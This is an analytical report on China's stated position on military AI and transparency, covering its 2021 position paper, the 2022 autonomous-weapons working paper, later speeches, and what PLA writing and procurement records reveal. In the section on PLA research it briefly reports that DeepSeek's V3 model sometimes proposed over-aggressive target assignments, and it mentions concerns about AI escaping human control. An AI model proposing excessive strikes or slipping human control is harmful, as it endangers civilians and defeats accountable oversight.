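# China's official position on transparency in military AI

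## What China has said about military AI since 2021

China has set out its official position on military artificial intelligence (AI) in a few public documents, the oldest from December 2021, and a larger number of speeches that mostly repeat them. In both, China says that states should use military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and leave humans responsible for the results. China publishes little about the AI systems of its own armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Analysts outside China disagree on how to interpret this, and much of their disagreement is about exact wording.

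Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. Military decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action to a commander, but do not fire. Software that helps pick targets is already in heavy use. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026, as Klare reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). A Chinese promise about "weapon systems" may therefore not cover software that only gives advice.

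China's statements in Geneva about military AI are declarations of policy, not treaty commitments. Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols, none of which deals with AI. Member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that this happened again in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled.

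A state can be open about military AI at two levels. Policy transparency is openness about intentions and principles, such as a public rule that a person must approve every strike. System transparency is openness about what particular systems do, how the armed forces test them and what role humans have in them. It covers, for example, how often a drone's recognition software mistakes a lorry for a tank, or whether the operator can still call off an attack when the enemy jams the radio link. If a government publishes a great deal about policy but nothing about systems, outsiders know what it says it wants but cannot tell whether any given weapon conforms to the stated policy.

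### The position paper of December 2021

On 13 December 2021 Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's sixth review conference. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Li called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The paper has a preamble and eight headings, and is fewer than a thousand words long. Under each heading, China makes requests of "countries" in general without describing its own practice.

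The first two headings concern relations between powers. On strategic security, China asks states, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI prudently, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. On military policies, it accepts that states will keep building advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but says they must never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes any attempt to exploit a lead in AI against another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

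China asks states to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and to reduce civilian casualties and prevent misuse. In the same passage, it also asks them to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each state apply its own standard on ethics, though not on law.

Under technological security, China writes, "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", and adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Human control is a required result, whereas states need only make efforts to ensure that a person can halt the system. The position paper does not define "relevant" or say what counts as control, so it is unclear whether a drone is under human control if a soldier launches it to circle until it finds a target and then loses contact with it. The remaining requests under this heading are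 that states improve the "security, reliability and manageability" of the technology, guarantee the security of AI data and restrict its military use.

On research and development, China asks for "self-restraint", a word it later drops. It also asks for "necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons", but only after states have considered the combat environment and the characteristics of the weapon. That qualification makes engineering sense, since a system that must stop an incoming missile within seconds cannot wait for lengthy human deliberation. But it also lets each state judge how far to reduce human involvement as fighting gets faster. Under the same heading, states must regard humans as "the final subject of responsibility", set up an accountability mechanism and train operators. Responsibility therefore never passes to the machine, but China does not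 say which human bears it (the programmer, the operator or the commander who gave the order) or whom the accountability mechanism should answer to.

On risk management, the next heading, China favours "tiered and categorized" regulation, meaning stricter control for more dangerous uses. It also asks states to limit proliferation and avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. On rule-making, it wants policy dialogue, contact with companies and researchers, and eventually a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. Under the last heading, international cooperation, China asks developed countries to help developing ones with governance. It opposes drawing ideological lines, overstretching the notion of national security and putting up "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

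The word "transparency" does not appear in the paper. China does not ask states to report on their AI systems, publish test results, notify others of deployments or admit inspectors. The closest passages are the preamble's hope that regulation will "promote mutual trust" and the request for "policy dialogue and exchanges" under rule-making. Yet several of China's requests concern the properties of AI systems. Outsiders cannot check whether an army's weapons have a working means of suspension, or were fielded prematurely, without information about those weapons. Other governments would therefore have little way to tell whether a state was complying.

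The paper's omission of reporting is limited evidence of China's position, because the paper was a short opening proposal and China may have left the subject for later negotiation. Whether later documents mention reporting is a better indication.

### Explainability in the Global AI Governance Initiative

In October 2023 China issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), a statement of principles for AI in general. Only one sentence concerns armed forces. In it, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when they research, develop and apply AI in the military field. The sentence closes a paragraph about developing AI for good and keeping it from terrorists and criminals, and it adds nothing to what the 2021 paper says under its first heading.

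Another paragraph seems more supportive of transparency. In it, China asks "R&D entities", meaning the organisations that build AI, to improve AI's "explainability and predictability", keep it under human control, and build technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". Explainability means, roughly, that a person can work out why a system produced its output. If the clause applies to weapons, China has asked for something fairly demanding.

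The explainability clause arguably applies to military AI. The Initiative covers AI as a whole and has no exemption for defence, and an arms manufacturer's laboratory is an R&D entity in the ordinary sense of the term. However, the clause is addressed to developers and does not mention weapons, while the sentence on military AI is in a separate paragraph addressed to governments.

In April 2025, eighteen months after the Initiative, China sent the United Nations a document specifically about military AI. It repeats, almost word for word, the Initiative's sentence on testing by risk level and tiered management, which comes immediately before the explainability clause. It then replaces the explainability clause with domestic laws, ethical guidelines and training. One omission from a short document is not conclusive, but it makes the Initiative weak evidence for any claim that China has called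 for explainable military AI.

Even the generous reading would provide little transparency. Engineers can make a system fully explainable to themselves and their own ministry without revealing anything about it to outsiders. China does not say who should do the reviewing, monitoring and tracing.

### What China added and dropped in 2025 and 2026

The foreign ministry's arms control department keeps a public list of its AI documents, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The list has seven entries from November 2022 to September 2025, and only one has the word "military" in its title. China submitted that document, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), in April 2025 under General Assembly resolution 79/239 of 2024. Seven months later, the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*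 (2025), a long white paper with four paragraphs on military AI. China also submitted a working paper on autonomous weapons in 2022. Its other statements are speeches, which came in quick succession in 2026, from the defence ministry in March, at UN meetings in June and September, and in October at the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

China refers again to human control of "relevant weapon systems" in both 2025 documents and in the speeches of March, June and October 2026, but does not define "relevant" in any of them. Neither 2025 document repeats the clause on suspension at any time. That was the only specific function that China said a weapon should have in the 2021 paper, which made the clause the easiest to turn into a test. China probably has not retracted it, since in both 2025 documents it cites the 2021 paper with approval and asks for AI that is "controllable",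 a word that in Chinese usage includes the ability to stop a system. Still, a government official would learn less about what China expects of a weapon from the 2025 documents than from the 2021 paper.

The white paper gives a new reason for human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". This may refer to a machine that goes beyond its orders. It may equally refer to people, since the State Council Information Office uses similar words in the paper's nuclear chapter, "unauthorized or accidental launch", for a failure in the chain of command. If the phrase refers to people, human control is partly meant to secure the leadership's authority over its own forces, which is different from protecting civilians but compatible with it.

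China's language on responsibility has mostly stayed the same since 2021, and the differences in English wording appear to come from translation. China used the phrase "final subject of responsibility" in 2021 and April 2025. In the later white paper, humans take "the ultimate responsibility", and in an October 2026 speech by Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department, they are "the ultimate responsible actors", as quoted in China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). A Chinese-language report of the same speech, 中国宁波网's *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素* (2026), has the phrase 最终责任主体, which translates literally as "final subject of responsibility".

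China's attitude to the technology itself has changed more. In 2021 China asked states for self-restraint in research and warned against premature use. Neither point appears in the April 2025 submission or the white paper's AI section. By June 2026 Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, was describing military AI as an irreversible trend in global military transformation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He was speaking at the first UN gathering devoted to the subject, which Klare notes the United States did not attend. He still put risk prevention first and asked for human control "at all times". But a state that considers a technology's spread irreversible has less reason to ask anyone to hold back from developing it, and China has largely moved from urging restraint to emphasizing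 management through risk assessment, training and domestic regulation.

In the November 2025 white paper, China also begins to describe its own conduct, whereas its 2021 requests were all about what "countries" should do. The government wrote that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that it advances its "military intelligence" (evidently intelligentization, the PLA's term for building AI into its weapons, command and operations) in line with global military trends and its own security needs. It also said that it strengthens military ethics and security education, and that it "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system and a risk response mechanism. These are the most concrete statements China has made about its own conduct in any of these documents, but they give little detail. Highlighting the need for a quality control system does not mean that one exists.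 The government names no regulation, responsible office or test procedure, and it gives no measure by which another state could judge whether China had broken its promise about an arms race.

In March 2026 the defence ministry extended its comments beyond weapons to AI's role in war decisions. Reporters had asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and to giving algorithms power over life and death, and warned of "technological runaway". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) includes his most widely reported remark,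 that the world of the film *The Terminator* might one day come true.

Jiang's phrase about AI affecting war decisions describes decision-support systems, which the older formula about weapon systems does not clearly cover. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that six months later, on 23 September, China's UN ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that humans must always hold the final power of decision. On its face, this too covers AI that gives advice as well as AI that fires weapons. Both statements need cautious reading, because Jiang was criticising the United States, "excessively" is vague, and a commander who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds has formally made the final decision. In October, Sun returned to the narrower formula about weapon systems.

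Sun gave the First Committee four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. None of them is new. Differentiated regulation corresponds to the tiered regulation of 2021, and inclusive consultation to the heading on rule-making. China had offered five principles in April 2025, and *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), delivered to the same committee a year before Sun's speech, sorted much the same material into three groups. Sun accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" and later in the speech said that states should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority", so the 2021 clause on absolute advantage was almost certainly aimed at the United States. In the Chinese report, he also objected to "small circle" governance alliances, by which Chinese officials mean rules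 that a few like-minded states draw up outside the UN.

China made no commitment to openness about military AI systems in these five years. The April 2025 submission does not mention transparency or ask states to report or publish anything. It offers "further exchanges" on China's concept of people-centred military AI, but these would concern policy rather than systems. The white paper discusses transparency at some length in connection with defence spending, nuclear weapons, arms transfers and activities in outer space, but its AI section does not use the word. Since the same document applies the concept to four other military subjects, the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. Judging by the summary and press accounts, the speeches of June and October 2026 did not mention transparency either.

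The exception came in February 2026, at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI. China did not sign the summit's final declaration. According to the foreign ministry's account of its delegate's speech, included in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China repeated the white paper's pledge to avoid an AI arms race and added that it would "maintain policy transparency".

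## China's case for openness about policy and not about systems

Chinese officers and scholars were using the term "policy transparency" long before the February 2026 summit. The term is part of a doctrine they developed for conventional and nuclear forces, under which a state should be open about its intentions but may decide how much to reveal about its weapons.

### The older doctrine of military transparency

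An early statement of the doctrine came in October 2007 from Luo Yuan, then a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, when China had just agreed to report its military budget to the UN. Luo (2007), in *China to increase military transparency*, used "policy transparency" to mean publishing documents such as defence white papers, from which other countries learn about a state's strategic intent, threat assessment, force plans and defence budget.

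Luo argued that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. He started from the formula "intention plus capability equals threat" and added that neither is a threat alone. He thought China's intent could hardly be more transparent, since its leaders had vowed for generations never to seek hegemony. In China-US Focus' *Being Open About Defense Plans and Managing Transparency* (2011), he gave the example of al-Qaeda, which was dangerous because of its intentions even though its weapons were simple and no secret. Chinese officials made the same argument. Kardon's *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (2010) quotes a statement from October 2009 that "transparency about strategic intentions is the most basic and important" kind.

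The formula does not support this ranking. If a threat requires both intention and capability, a state can reassure others by showing that it lacks either, and capability is usually easier to check. A government can also change its intentions much faster than it can build an army. The al-Qaeda example shows that visible weapons do not reassure when intentions are hostile, but Luo needed to show that declared good intentions reassure when weapons are hidden.

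Luo also called military transparency "relative and not absolute", because Western governments keep secrets too. Teng (2012), in *Strategic Transparency*, cited the F-117 stealth fighter, which the United States developed in secret partly to keep it as a trump card. These comparisons show that a state may keep some secrets, but not which ones. In 2011 Luo drew a much stronger conclusion, that military transparency is "a domestic affair" and that other states "have no right to intervene".

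The best argument for the doctrine is that secrecy protects weaker countries. Luo wrote that rich countries use transparency to show off their power and deter others, whereas poor ones protect themselves "by being ambiguous rather than specific". Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. An enemy that knows the number and location of a country's warheads can plan to destroy them all in a first strike, but an enemy that doesn't know must assume that some would survive. Teng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, therefore argued in Beijing Review (2012) that revealing China's small arsenal would "invalidate that deterrent". Later in the article, he retold the story of the "empty fortress" from a classic Chinese novel, in which a commander with almost no troops makes the enemy suspect a trap. He also argued that questions about the number and deployment of China's nuclear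 weapons were unimportant because China had pledged in 1964 never to use them first.

Luo and Teng were researchers at state institutions and did not speak for the government. But the government has since adopted their central claim in its position on nuclear weapons. In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and that each state should decide voluntarily what else to disclose.

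### The February 2026 promise

The summit in Spain was the third on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs's English translation of the ministry's account, Li combined the promises on policy transparency and an arms race with a plan to "advance military intelligentization". As in its nuclear doctrine, China continues to build the capability, makes a pledge about its intentions, and offers to be open about policy.

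China's arms-race pledge is weaker than its nuclear pledge of no first use, which rules out a particular act. Other states would know if China used nuclear weapons first, even if they learned too late. No comparable act would show that China had broken the arms-race pledge, and because China says that it follows global military trends, it could describe almost any expansion of its military AI as keeping pace with others.

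Luo's definition of policy transparency also covers more than China has disclosed about AI. He included the defence budget and plans for building up the armed forces, but the white paper's section on military AI contains no plan or spending figure. China could publish both without revealing how any system works.

The case for keeping systems secret may be stronger for AI than for older weapons. A published test report might reveal which vehicles a drone's recognition software confuses, and an enemy could then build decoys to exploit the error. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily journalist whose commentary Geopolitechs summarises, wrote after the summit that military AI involves such sensitive secrets that international rules would be extremely hard to verify, and that each side would fear the other was cheating. Jin considered this an obstacle for the United States as much as for China.

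### Controllability and responsibility as national duties

China's demands for controllability (the ability to direct and stop a system) and human responsibility fit this doctrine because each state can write its own rules, apply them and judge whether it has complied, without showing anything to outsiders. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left controllability to domestic rules and training, which it said countries should establish "based on their national conditions".

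States already review the legality of their own new weapons, so this arrangement is not unusual. But China once considered such reviews inadequate for autonomous weapons. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) objected that national reviews "vary from state to state" and that their findings have "no binding legal force". It also rejected "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. China was discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2016 and military AI in general in 2025, so the two positions do not contradict each other outright. Still, "human control" is now central to China's position, and China has not supplied the strict definition it asked for.

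The responsibility clause is even less specific about people. *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the Chinese text of the April 2025 submission, names 人类 (humanity, or humans in general) as the party ultimately responsible. The clause therefore makes no particular person or office accountable. It also does not specify whether the responsible person would answer to a military superior, a court, another government or the victims, or what would happen to someone found at fault. In 2021 China asked states to set up an accountability mechanism, but the 2025 submission does not repeat that request.

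The PLA's newspaper is clearer about which human is responsible. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA Daily for phrases that say a human commander must make the final decision or be responsible for it. The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. Lim treats the counts as evidence of an institutional commitment and not of sincerity, because the newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The counts suggest that the PLA wants a commander to answer for an AI-assisted strike, presumably to superiors and ultimately to the commission, but not to foreign governments or victims.

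### The 2022 line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China has proposed one rule that would apply to all states. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group, suggested prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons.

The table applies them to a hypothetical loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. A soldier launches it towards enemy lines. Its software searches for armoured vehicles and selects one, and the drone dives at it without human approval. The soldier can recall the drone by radio until the final seconds. The software does not change after launch.

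| Characteristic | China's wording | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Yes. It carries a warhead. |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | Probably not. It picks the target alone, but the soldier can intervene throughout most of the flight. |
| Impossibility for termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | No. The soldier can recall it. |
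| Indiscriminate killing | killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No. It searches for one type of target, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. |
| Evolution | the device can "learn autonomously" and expand its capabilities beyond human expectations | No. Its software is fixed. |

The munition clearly has only one of the five characteristics. China proposes a legal prohibition only on weapons with "all of the five", so the recall function alone would exempt the munition. States could add to the list, since China writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five.

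The munition would still have to meet China's criteria for acceptable weapons. China says these weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law and allow humans to suspend them at any time. The munition might qualify if its software can tell a tank from a school bus reliably enough.

If the manufacturer removes the radio link, the drone chooses its own target and nobody can stop it. It then has the first three characteristics, but the ban does not cover it because it still searches for one type of target and does not learn. It does not qualify as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper does not say what should happen to weapons in neither category, and these could include many of the weapons that worry other governments.

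The fourth characteristic narrows the ban further. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could lawfully use as described. China invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, and its working paper is not a final treaty text. But more precise definitions would not widen the ban much if a weapon still had to meet all five characteristics.

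Outsiders also could not apply the test by looking at the weapon. The drone with a recall function might look identical to the one without, and a software update could add or remove the function. Programming also determines whether the drone returns home or continues its attack if jamming cuts the radio link. China says that countries "should decide on their own specific measures" for acceptable weapons, and it does not name anyone to check which category a weapon belongs in.

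### Whether weakness still justifies secrecy

Some Chinese writers expected the PLA to become more open as it grew stronger. Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote in *Understanding China's Military Transparency* (2013) that China would become more transparent as it grew more confident in its own strength and in the good intentions of others. He thought that China still lagged behind Western powers and had to prepare for outside intervention over Taiwan. Kardon had made a similar prediction three years earlier. He argued that China had reason to be secretive while it was weak, but would begin to have reason to display its capabilities as it became strong, because a strong state can deter others by showing what it has.

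Kardon also saw that China might substitute display for disclosure. China presented its 2009 military parade, with 52 new weapon systems, as a step towards transparency, but the parade did not show whether the PLA could use them effectively in combat. The difference matters even more for AI because spectators cannot see software.

By February 2026 the foreign ministry was describing China as "a major artificial intelligence power". That description is hard to reconcile with a general claim to the protection Luo reserved for poor nations, especially since he also wrote that big military powers should become transparent first. The argument is stronger when applied only to the United States. Jin described China as "rapidly catching up" in military AI, and a state that is behind may reasonably hide how far behind it is. But China is much stronger than most of its neighbours, and it has not offered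 them more information about its military AI than it gives the United States.

Ambiguity also undermines the pledge to avoid an arms race. In the empty fortress story, the bluff works because the enemy overestimates the danger and retreats, but a rival that overestimates China's military AI may decide to build more of its own. In its April 2025 submission, China asks states to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations", which are more likely when governments have to guess at each other's capabilities.

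### A promise of human control without evidence

If a weapon goes wrong, other governments can quote China's promise of human control back at it. The promise may also influence Chinese officers and engineers, who have to work under it. But a state that does not keep humans in control can make the same promise just as easily as one that does, so the promise alone does not help a rival tell which kind of state it faces. Luo himself gave competitors a reason for doubt when he wrote in 2007 that transparency between potential rivals could be "both true and untrue", mixing real information with "hot air" for deterrence or deceit.

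Luo and Zhou would reply that evidence is of little use without trust. Luo complained that people who already saw China as a threat would never be satisfied, however much it told them, and Zhou held that transparency comes only as a result of trust. They are partly right, since a suspicious government can dismiss a favourable test report as staged. But Luo also called transparency the means to mutual confidence. If each depends on the other, states can begin only with small steps that require little trust. Luo recommended gradual steps of this kind.

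China has accepted much more than small steps for other weapons. According to the white paper, it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, and it supports a verification mechanism for biological weapons. It therefore does not object to outside inspection in principle. But those treaties ban whole classes of weapons for all their members, and an inspector could learn far more about how China would fight from the targeting software of a drone in service than from confirming that a factory makes no nerve gas.

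Governments have options between issuing a declaration and accepting an inspection. China notified other countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, which reduced the risk of a misunderstanding without revealing the missile's design. For AI, a government could say what its drones do when they lose contact with their operators, or describe how it tests a recall function, without publishing the software. In the 2022 working paper, China supported exchanges on reducing risk through "case studies, scenario workshop, practice exchanges", but it did not commit to presenting a Chinese system at any of them.

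At least one Chinese scholar, Jiang Tianjiao, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees a need for more information. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for more research on actual military AI applications to establish what "meaningful human control" looks like in practice. Jiang also finds too little unclassified analysis of how AI interacts with space, cyber and nuclear systems.

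## What is publicly known about the PLA's AI systems

The most detailed public information about the PLA's AI comes from texts its officers, researchers and purchasing offices wrote for readers inside China. The material China produces for foreign governments is easier to find but much less specific.

### Defence white papers and an attempt to rate them

China published its first defence white paper in 1998 and then issued a new one about every two years for more than a decade. Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the 2019 edition noted the PLA's growing interest in "intelligence" in warfare, but that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

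Before military AI became an issue, Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010) of the US National Defense University tried to measure how much defence white papers reveal. In *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, they divided the contents of a white paper into 19 categories, such as doctrine, armaments, budget trends and planned procurement, and gave each a colour. A category was red if the paper had no relevant information, orange if it listed or identified something, yellow if it described it, and green if it analysed it. For example, China's 2008 paper stated that the air force protects the country's airspace and was moving towards offensive as well as defensive operations. They rated it yellow for missions because neighbouring countries still could not tell what to expect Chinese aircraft to do.

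The method produces no overall score. The 2008 paper received medium ratings for its account of China's security environment and national goals, and a mix of medium and high ratings for general defence policy. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found a modest improvement between 1998 and 2008, which left China roughly level with India and most of Southeast Asia but well below Japan and South Korea. In *Chinese Military Transparency*, Saunders and Rustici (2011) rated the 2010 paper lower than the 2008 paper and found nothing in it about specific weapon systems. IGCC (2012), a University of California institute, used a different index and calculated that China met 43 percent of its criteria in 2011, compared with 50 percent for Russia and 88 percent for Japan.

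These ratings are dated, and Kiselycznyk and Saunders based them only on white papers, without checking whether the contents were true. Their categories concern the size, structure, cost and purpose of a force, so a country could rate well on all of them without explaining how its targeting software works or how often it fails.

### Parades, exhibitions and state media

On 3 September 2025 the PLA held a large parade in Beijing. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the uncrewed equipment on show, including ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the defence ministry and the main state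 newspapers had advertised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the participating forces in the weeks before the parade. As examples, the People's Daily cited uncrewed combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and the use of AI to register and monitor equipment. The last two have little to do with fighting.

A parade shows that the hardware exists, at least as a display model. At arms exhibitions, manufacturers also describe what their products can do, but those products may be for export or may never have been sold.

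Wang and colleagues found that Chinese state media cover AI in supply and transport in depth, which they rarely do for weapons. Local units of the army, navy and air force have reported using AI to manage their warehouses. This is the best public evidence that the PLA routinely uses AI, but it concerns the applications that worry other governments least.

Less has been reported about weapons. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm-control software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them while they divided up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. This was a university trial and does not show that any combat unit has the system. The operator presumably does not steer each drone, since nobody could steer 200 individually. It is unclear whether the operator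 of an armed swarm would approve each attack or only the mission as a whole.

### What PLA authors write for each other

Wang and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew on 16 journals, some published by PLA institutions and the rest Chinese AI and defence journals that often publish PLA researchers. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA authors were working on recognising targets in images and radar signals, combining information from different sensors, coordinating drones and keeping data links open under jamming.

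Some PLA writing describes systems with very little human involvement. In January 2025, two officers from an air defence brigade wrote in the PLA Daily that a commander's staff could publish a list of targets in real time, much as a delivery app publishes orders. A decision-support system would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes itself and end by "autonomously closing the kill chain". This is hard to reconcile with a promise of human control, unless a person approves the target list or the final launch. However, this was a newspaper essay about a concept, written by officers who do not set PLA policy.

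The RAND study cannot show how much of this research reaches the troops. Wang and colleagues often had only abstracts and could not reliably tell important articles from trivial ones. They found conceptual discussion of faster decision-making and cooperation between autonomous systems in PLA publications, but no concrete applications. The swarm test shown on state television came after their review period, so that finding may be somewhat out of date.

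Chinese authors often write frankly about problems with military AI. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by authors with PLA affiliations. Some worried that the PLA's testing and evaluation practices were not robust enough, and that untrustworthy systems might kill civilians or hit friendly forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* covers articles from 2025 that raise similar doubts. Experts at a PLA artillery academy warned that the V3 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download, sometimes proposed over-aggressive target assignments. Evaluations at defence research institutes had used small samples, and the results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. These are the closest thing to public test results for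 PLA-related AI, but they come from researchers trying out a model, not from the trials a system must pass before the PLA accepts it.

Wang and colleagues found little in the open literature about escalation or about AI that escapes human control. Their possible explanations include a lack of interest, a division of labour with civilian experts, and discussion in classified journals. The lack of open discussion therefore does not show that the PLA ignores these risks.

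### What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA also publishes requests for companies to bid on its contracts. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the relevant documents, then read a large subset themselves, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

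Many of the requests are specific. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described a tool for producing deepfakes from a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Others asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, calculate satellite orbits, or predict how political events abroad would develop. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA publishes such details partly to attract commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. If so, this openness is a by-product of procurement, and the PLA could end it at any time.

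Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few concern assessing damage after a strike. The PLA Daily essay goes further, describing software that also assigns weapons. The PLA may be more cautious in what it buys than its officers are in what they write. It is equally possible that the more sensitive requests are classified.

The sample is clearly biased towards small and experimental projects. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapon systems, and many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Outsiders may therefore know more about the PLA's translation software than about its missile guidance systems. The researchers could not determine which requests led to working products, or how well any of these performed. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual requests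 because of their sensitivity, so others cannot easily check the findings.

Contract awards are slightly better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier, though they don't prove that the supplier delivered something usable. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and found that established defence companies and institutes still lead, while newer commercial vendors and research institutions play a significant secondary role.

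### Commercial language models in the PLA

Since 2025, many new findings have concerned language models that Chinese companies built for civilian use. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of procurement documents over about six months in which the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek, and reported that private firms had won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's model family, according to *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*.

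*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several of these procurement notices. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In May, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. The paper says the PLA "is deploying" commercial models but concedes that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. It argues for tighter export controls, so its examples are not a representative sample.

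Chinese military researchers have trained domestic AI systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Patents can also show what a design is for. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found a December 2024 application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed to train a military language model on intelligence from satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. The application does not show that the model was built, because an inventor can patent a method without building it.

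In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published further procurement records. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and build AI agents. If it now does so, outsiders have almost no chance of seeing it, and the companies that made the models may not see it either.

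The Pentagon's most recent annual report on China's military, from December 2025, also discusses language models. In the passage that DefenseScoop quotes, officials wrote that China's companies and universities had narrowed the gap with leading US models during 2024, and that such models are "useful for a range of military applications". The officials were describing possible uses, and the passage does not identify any system in service.

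### Reading one procurement notice

In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system built around a DeepSeek model. McFaul and Bresnick quote the functions the unit wanted: translation, extraction of key information, question answering, document drafting, analysis of flight paths, and comparison of images.

The language functions would let an analyst ask questions in Chinese about a large collection of foreign reports and get a draft summary. The other two functions suggest that the unit also works with aircraft tracks and photographs, perhaps from satellites. DeepSeek's main models at the time handled only text, so the contractor would probably have had to add other software for the images. For example, the system might detect that tanker aircraft had started flying from an unfamiliar airfield, compare this week's picture of the airfield with last week's, and draft a note for a superior officer.

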